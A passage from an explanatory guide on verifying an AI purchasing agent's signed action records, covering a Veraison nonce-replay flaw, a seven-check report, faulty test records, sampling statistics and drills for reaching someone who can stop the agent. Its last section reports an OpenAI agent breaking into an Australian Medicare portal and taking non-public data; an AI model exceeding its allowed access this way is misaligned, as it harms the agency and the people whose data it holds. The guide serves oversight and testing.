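The verifier can have faults too. Project Veraison is widely used open-source software for checking platform evidence. Sokolov (2026), in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, found that one of its modules for TPM evidence never compared the nonce in the quote with the nonce it had sent, so an old quote still passed. The software also copied the new nonce into its report, making it look as if the check had been done.

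For Harbour Foods, this would mean a provider could capture a quote while its machine ran approved software, then change the software and keep presenting the old quote. Sokolov confirmed the fault by running one module and found the same omission in the source code of a second. Three modules for other kinds of hardware did make the comparison.

Sokolov reported the problem on 28 June 2026 and showed that a two-part repair made the replayed quote fail. On 10 July a contributor proposed a change that made the nonce available for comparison and added replay tests. A maintainer approved the change, but it left out the rule that compares the nonce. It is unclear whether the project has since completed the repair, so anyone who relies on these modules should submit an old quote and check that the verifier rejects it.

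### Seven separate results

A verifier should report seven results for each record. A single word such as "valid" would hide which questions it had actually answered.

| Check | Question for the October record | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Did the recorder's key sign these exact contents? | Whether the contents are true |
| Action match | Do the record, Ruiz's approval and the payment instruction concern the same action? | Whether the bank carried it out |
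| Organisation | Is Harbour Foods a real company, and did it sign a statement that buy-7 acts for it? | Whether it approved this payment |
| Approver | Did the key registered to Ruiz sign the approval? | Whether she read the screen |
| Authority | Did payment rule PR-3, version 5, let her approve this payment, and did she do so before it ran? | Whether the rule was sensible |
| Status | Were the keys, posts and permissions valid at the times given? | Whether they are valid now |
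| Acceptance | Does the relying party trust the sources behind these results enough to act on them? | Whether another relying party would agree |

If the relying party requires platform evidence or a log receipt, the report needs an extra line for each.

Mih and colleagues allow five results for each check: `pass`, `fail`, `not_evaluated`, `unsupported` and `indeterminate`. Only `pass` counts as a pass. `unsupported` means that the verifier can't interpret a required format, and `indeterminate` means that it can read the records but lacks the information to decide. The relying party then makes its own decision about acceptance.

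Suppose a junior clerk had approved the payment with a properly registered key. The report might be:

```
signature       pass
action match    pass
organisation    pass
approver        pass
authority       fail            PR-3 version 5 requires the controller
status          not_evaluated
acceptance      reject
```

Here the approver check applies to the clerk named in the record. Someone who saw only "rejected" might spend a day looking for a forged signature. This report shows that the signatures are valid but the wrong person used the approval screen.

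### Records that must fail

Besides checking that the verifier accepts good records, Harbour Foods should give it altered copies of the October record and compare the results with the list below. Each row gives the first check that shouldn't pass. In every case the relying party must refuse the record, at least until someone supplies the missing evidence.

| Faulty record | Expected result |
|---|---|
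| Someone changes €18,400 to €18,401 after the recorder signs | Signature: `fail` |
| The recorder signs the altered amount, but Ruiz's approval still covers €18,400 | Action match: `fail` |
| The record contains Ruiz's genuine approval of another invoice | Action match: `fail` |
| The amount has no currency | Action match: `indeterminate` |
| The record names Corvo Freight as the deploying organisation, but buy-7's agent statement comes from Harbour Foods | Organisation: `fail` |
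| A fraudster copies Harbour Foods' LEI and has no signed agent statement | Organisation: `fail` |
| The record says "approved by Ana Ruiz" and contains no signed approval | Approver: `fail` |
| A junior clerk approved the payment | Authority: `fail` |
| The approver's status is "none", although the payment exceeds €10,000 | Authority: `fail` |
| Ruiz signed at 10:05, after the payment | Authority: `fail` |
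| Buy-7 paid the invoice as two sums of €9,200 without approval, and the rule covers the invoice total | Authority: `fail` |
| Harbour Foods had revoked Ruiz's key at 09:30 that morning | Status: `fail` |
| A record of a payment on 3 December names Ben Okafor as agent owner | Status: `fail` |
| The verifier can't obtain the history of the approver directory | Status: `indeterminate` |
| Everything matches, but the auditor got the directory's key from the record itself | Acceptance: `reject` |

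A verifier can't detect the split payment from one record. It has to look for other payments on the same invoice.

The last row tests whether an approval was verified or only accepted. To verify it, the auditor needs a directory key that Harbour Foods supplied separately.

Software that rejected every record would pass every test in this table. Mih and colleagues therefore pair each faulty record with a copy in which only the fault is fixed, and require that copy to pass. The pair also reveals when a check has silently stopped running, because both records then get the same result.

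The first set of tests has 27 cases: one good record, thirteen faulty ones and thirteen repaired copies. A test case becomes final only when software from two different parties produces the expected results from the same data. As of August 2026, the set still needed matching results from a second party's software.

The companion draft reports a trial in which two independently written programs agreed on only a minority of the test cases, partly because of a condition that neither side had written down. Harbour Foods should ask its auditor to run different verification software from the platform provider's, because if both use the same software, both could make the same mistake.

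### Testing a sample of real records

Harbour Foods can use altered records to test the verifier, and a random sample of real records to test whether its records are reliable. If it checks a sample of 59 and finds no failures, it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of its records are faulty.

If exactly 5% were faulty, each randomly chosen record would have a 95% chance of being good. The chance that all of them were good would be:

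```
58 records: 0.95^58 ≈ 0.051
59 records: 0.95^59 ≈ 0.048
```

With 59 records, a clean sample would occur less than 5% of the time, and a higher failure rate would make it even less likely. With 58, the chance is still slightly above 5%. A stricter limit needs a much larger sample:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean records needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

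Finding no faults in a sample of 59 records doesn't show that faults are very rare. If 1% of all records were faulty, Harbour Foods would still have about a 55% chance of finding none in the sample.

If the sample contains one failure, Harbour Foods can't replace that record and keep the same claim. With one failure in 59, the failure rate could be nearly 8% at the same confidence. A company that wants to allow for one failure has to choose a sample of 93 before it starts. It should count an `indeterminate` result as a failure, since an auditor couldn't use that record either.

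Harbour Foods should draw the sample from the bank statement and then look for the matching records. A sample from the record store could never include a payment that the recorder had missed.

If only 2% of buy-7's payments need approval, a sample of 59 will contain about one with Ruiz's name, which is too few to test the approver field. Harbour Foods needs a separate sample of 59 payments above €10,000 for that test.

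### Reaching someone who can stop the agent

A record can pass every check and still give a contact address that nobody reads in time. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. The breach shows how much time a weak contact route can waste, even when the sender knows which organisation to reach.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament:

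| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent, researching medical spending, breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident after reviewing past agent runs |
| 10 September, 02:42 | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security problems to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
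| 11 September, 14:12 | The agency's security team finds the email in a daily sweep of the inbox |
| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability |

Nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours, although the agency has a round-the-clock security operations centre. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after the email. The government made the breach public on 24 September, when Coker (2026) reported the prime minister's criticism of OpenAI's response in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.

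The inbox caused only a small part of the delay. OpenAI's email came 83 days after the breach and about four weeks after its security team had documented it. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better. The incident also led to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which covers reporting obligations and how agencies escalate such incidents.

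In this case the company behind the agent was trying to reach the organisation it had harmed. A supplier who notices buy-7 paying the wrong account has to reach the company behind the agent, and probably knows less about whom to call. Either message can be delivered and then sit in an inbox. Checking that a test email to `agent-questions@harbourfoods.example` doesn't bounce would not detect this fault.

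Harbour Foods can test the whole route with a drill:

1. It gives someone outside the company a copy of one action record. This should be the copy a supplier would receive, with Ruiz's and Okafor's names hidden. The person may use public sources but gets no other help.
2. At a time the responders don't know in advance, the outsider reports that buy-7 seems to be paying the wrong account and asks someone to stop it. At least one drill should take place at a weekend.
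3. An observer notes when a person first replies, when the report reaches someone with permission to stop the agent, and when that person stops it.
4. The observer has buy-7 propose a small test payment and confirms that the gateway refuses it.
5. The responder restarts buy-7, which shows whether anyone available has permission to do so.

The drill fails if the outsider gets only an automatic reply, if Harbour Foods and the platform provider each refer the outsider to the other, or if the person who answers can't stop the agent. It also fails if the agent's screen shows "disabled" but the test payment still goes through.

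The time limit should depend on what the agent can do while everyone waits. If buy-7 makes ten payments a day, a delay of 36 hours allows about 15 more payments. An hour would be a reasonable limit for an agent that pays invoices, but a day might be short enough for one that requests price lists.

If a report is enough to stop an agent, a competitor could send false ones to interrupt Harbour Foods' purchasing. The responder should ask for the record's identifier and signature, which a stranger is unlikely to have, and hold new payments while checking the report. Holding payments for an hour usually does little harm. The responder should not cancel orders or delete the agent's permissions until someone has confirmed the problem.

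Harbour Foods should repeat the drill twice a year and whenever the agent owner, the platform provider or the contact address changes. When Mei Tan takes over from Okafor on 1 December, the register of posts will show the new name immediately, but Harbour Foods will need a drill to check whether the alarm reaches Tan.
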